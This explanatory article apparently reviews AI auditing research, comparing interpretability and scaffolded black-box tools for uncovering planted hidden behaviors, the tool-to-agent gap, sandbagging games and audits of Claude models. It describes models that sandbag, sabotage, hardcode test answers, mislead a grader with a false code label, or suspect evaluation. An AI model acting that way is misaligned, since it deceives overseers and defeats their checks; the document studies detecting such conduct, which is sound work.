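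The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and each configuration adds at most one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits up to ten guesses and succeeds if any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on every model. The table gives some of the results.

| Tool added to chat | Reads or edits activations | Success |
|---|---|---|
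| Text completion, scaffolded | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, scaffolded | No | 53.2% |
| Prefill, scaffolded | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. "Scaffolded" means a second language model writes many varied prompts for the tool, runs them and returns the results. Scaffolding raised success with text completion by more than 20 points without any new access to the target, a larger gain than any interpretability tool produced.

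The best scaffolded tools beat interpretability on this benchmark, but the comparison doesn't hold effort equal. The 25,000-token limit doesn't count tool outputs, so the scaffolded tools can use a second model and draw many more samples from the target without using up the investigator's tokens. The agent can also aim their prompts at a suspected behavior. The SAE tool reports latents from 50 fixed, generic prompts, which puts it at a disadvantage when a behavior appears only in certain contexts. Running the SAE on the prompts the scaffolded tools generate would be a fairer comparison.

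Averages also hide how much success depends on the target's training. The next table compares the average success with five activation-based tools to success with chat alone. The tools are SAEs, activation oracles, the logit lens (which reads likely next words from a middle layer) and two kinds of steering.

| How the target learned its behavior | Training against confession | Change in success |
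|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples only | 6.7 points higher |
| Conversations | Examples only | roughly unchanged |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

Interpretability helped with the first kind of model and hurt with the last, so benchmarks built from only one or the other would have led to opposite conclusions. The average change over all four kinds is close to zero. Steering toward honesty lowers that average with a drop of 13 points overall, so the other four tools must have produced an average gain of about 3 points. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any kind of model.

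The results of the leading tool, scaffolded text completion, depend just as much on how the models were trained. It found the behavior in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned it from documents, which are raw text. Its overall rate of 58 percent implies a rate of only about 31 percent on models that had learned the behavior from conversations. On the hardest models, which were trained with conversations and KTO, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

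Individual cases show which baselines a successful tool beats. One model is skeptical of AI regulation when users discuss specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs on the document-trained version with weaker concealment. Adding SAEs raised this to 8, because latents about AI governance led the agent to ask about policy. Activation oracles led to 14 successes, and scaffolded prefill and text completion, which don't need access to activations, led to 15 each. SAEs clearly helped compared with chat alone, but they gave no advantage over these simpler methods.

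### Good evidence that investigators fail to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without an investigator agent, by having a language model judge whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause is that the agent doesn't always use the tools it has. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without scaffolding, the agent never used it. Another is that a tool's output can distract the agent. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. The agent can also see the right evidence and fail to understand it. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code, the SAE showed latents about the format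 of programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding.

The gap makes a tool's own score a poor substitute for an audit. It also makes a failed audit ambiguous, because SAEs may have supplied too little information, or Haiku 4.5 may have been too weak to use what they supplied. Repeating the benchmark with a stronger agent, both with and without the tool, would help to separate these explanations.

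### Models with nothing to find

*AuditBench* doesn't penalize wrong guesses, and every model in it has a hidden behavior. A real auditor also has to recognize a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included harmless models in a test of whether investigators can detect sandbagging (a model deliberately doing worse on an evaluation than it could). One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The other team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

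The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and misjudged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered them. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Training a model on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

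Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the investigators had learned the answers. SAEs showed some promise, but the researchers say this is not strong evidence that the team could have won by using SAEs. An investigator who knows the answer can pick the right latent out of thousands. This design can therefore suggest that a tool is worth testing, but it can't support even the first claim about the tool's use in a blind audit.

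Audits can also succeed without interpretability if the model doesn't hide what it does. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), an experienced human auditor had two hours to find which three of five models had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated agent had already tested all five in about 2,100 conversations. The auditor classified every model correctly, while the agent's summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor caught the other two by reading individual transcripts, so a new tool should have to beat a baseline that includes reading them.

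### Behavior nobody planted

The standard objection to all these games is that planted behaviors are unlike natural ones. Researchers usually plant a behavior with a short, narrow round of training, and Minder and colleagues found earlier that such training leaves traces in activations that simple tools can read. A behavior that emerged gradually from many kinds of training might be more spread out and harder to find. The Taboo results support this objection, since adding unrelated data removed an advantage for activation-based tools.

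Planted behaviors could also be harder to detect than real ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than one that sandbags by accident or has to reason its way to doing so, because the directly trained model never writes down a plan.

Defenders of auditing games reply that researchers can count what an audit missed only if they already know the answer, which requires planting the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues add that researchers can plant behaviors in many ways and trust tools that work across them. The first point is a good reason to run the games, and the second is a sensible standard for judging tools. But the activation-based tools in *AuditBench* don't yet meet that standard, because their average benefit changed sign across four kinds of planting. The games can provide more convincing evidence that a tool is weak than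 that a strong one would work elsewhere.

Audits of real models provide a different kind of evidence, because nobody planted the behavior being investigated. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left untranslated. They found such examples, which confirmed the explanation. The NLA helped to find the cause but didn't discover the behavior, since the strange answers were already visible.

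Other findings are harder to confirm. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a programming feature it had been told to avoid and added a label to its code saying it hadn't. NLA descriptions presented the label as a way to mislead a grader. Anthropic also reports that NLAs showed signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on 26 percent of problems from a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations.

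Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model toward thinking it was being tested, and it fell or stayed level when they made the tests more realistic. But in a blackmail test, NLAs detected less suspicion than the model openly stated, apparently because the researchers read only 50 tokens from each long response. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests, but not for estimating how often the model suspects it is being tested.

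These audits had no group of equally skilled investigators working without NLAs, so they can't show that investigators found anything with NLAs that they would have missed with a method that takes fewer resources. In the language case, someone might have found the faulty examples by searching the training data for English questions with foreign answers. Researchers could test this with the early version of Opus 4.6, whose behavior arose naturally and has a known cause. They could give the model to agents that don't know the cause, some with NLAs and some with only the transcripts and a data search, and allow each group the same number of attempts.
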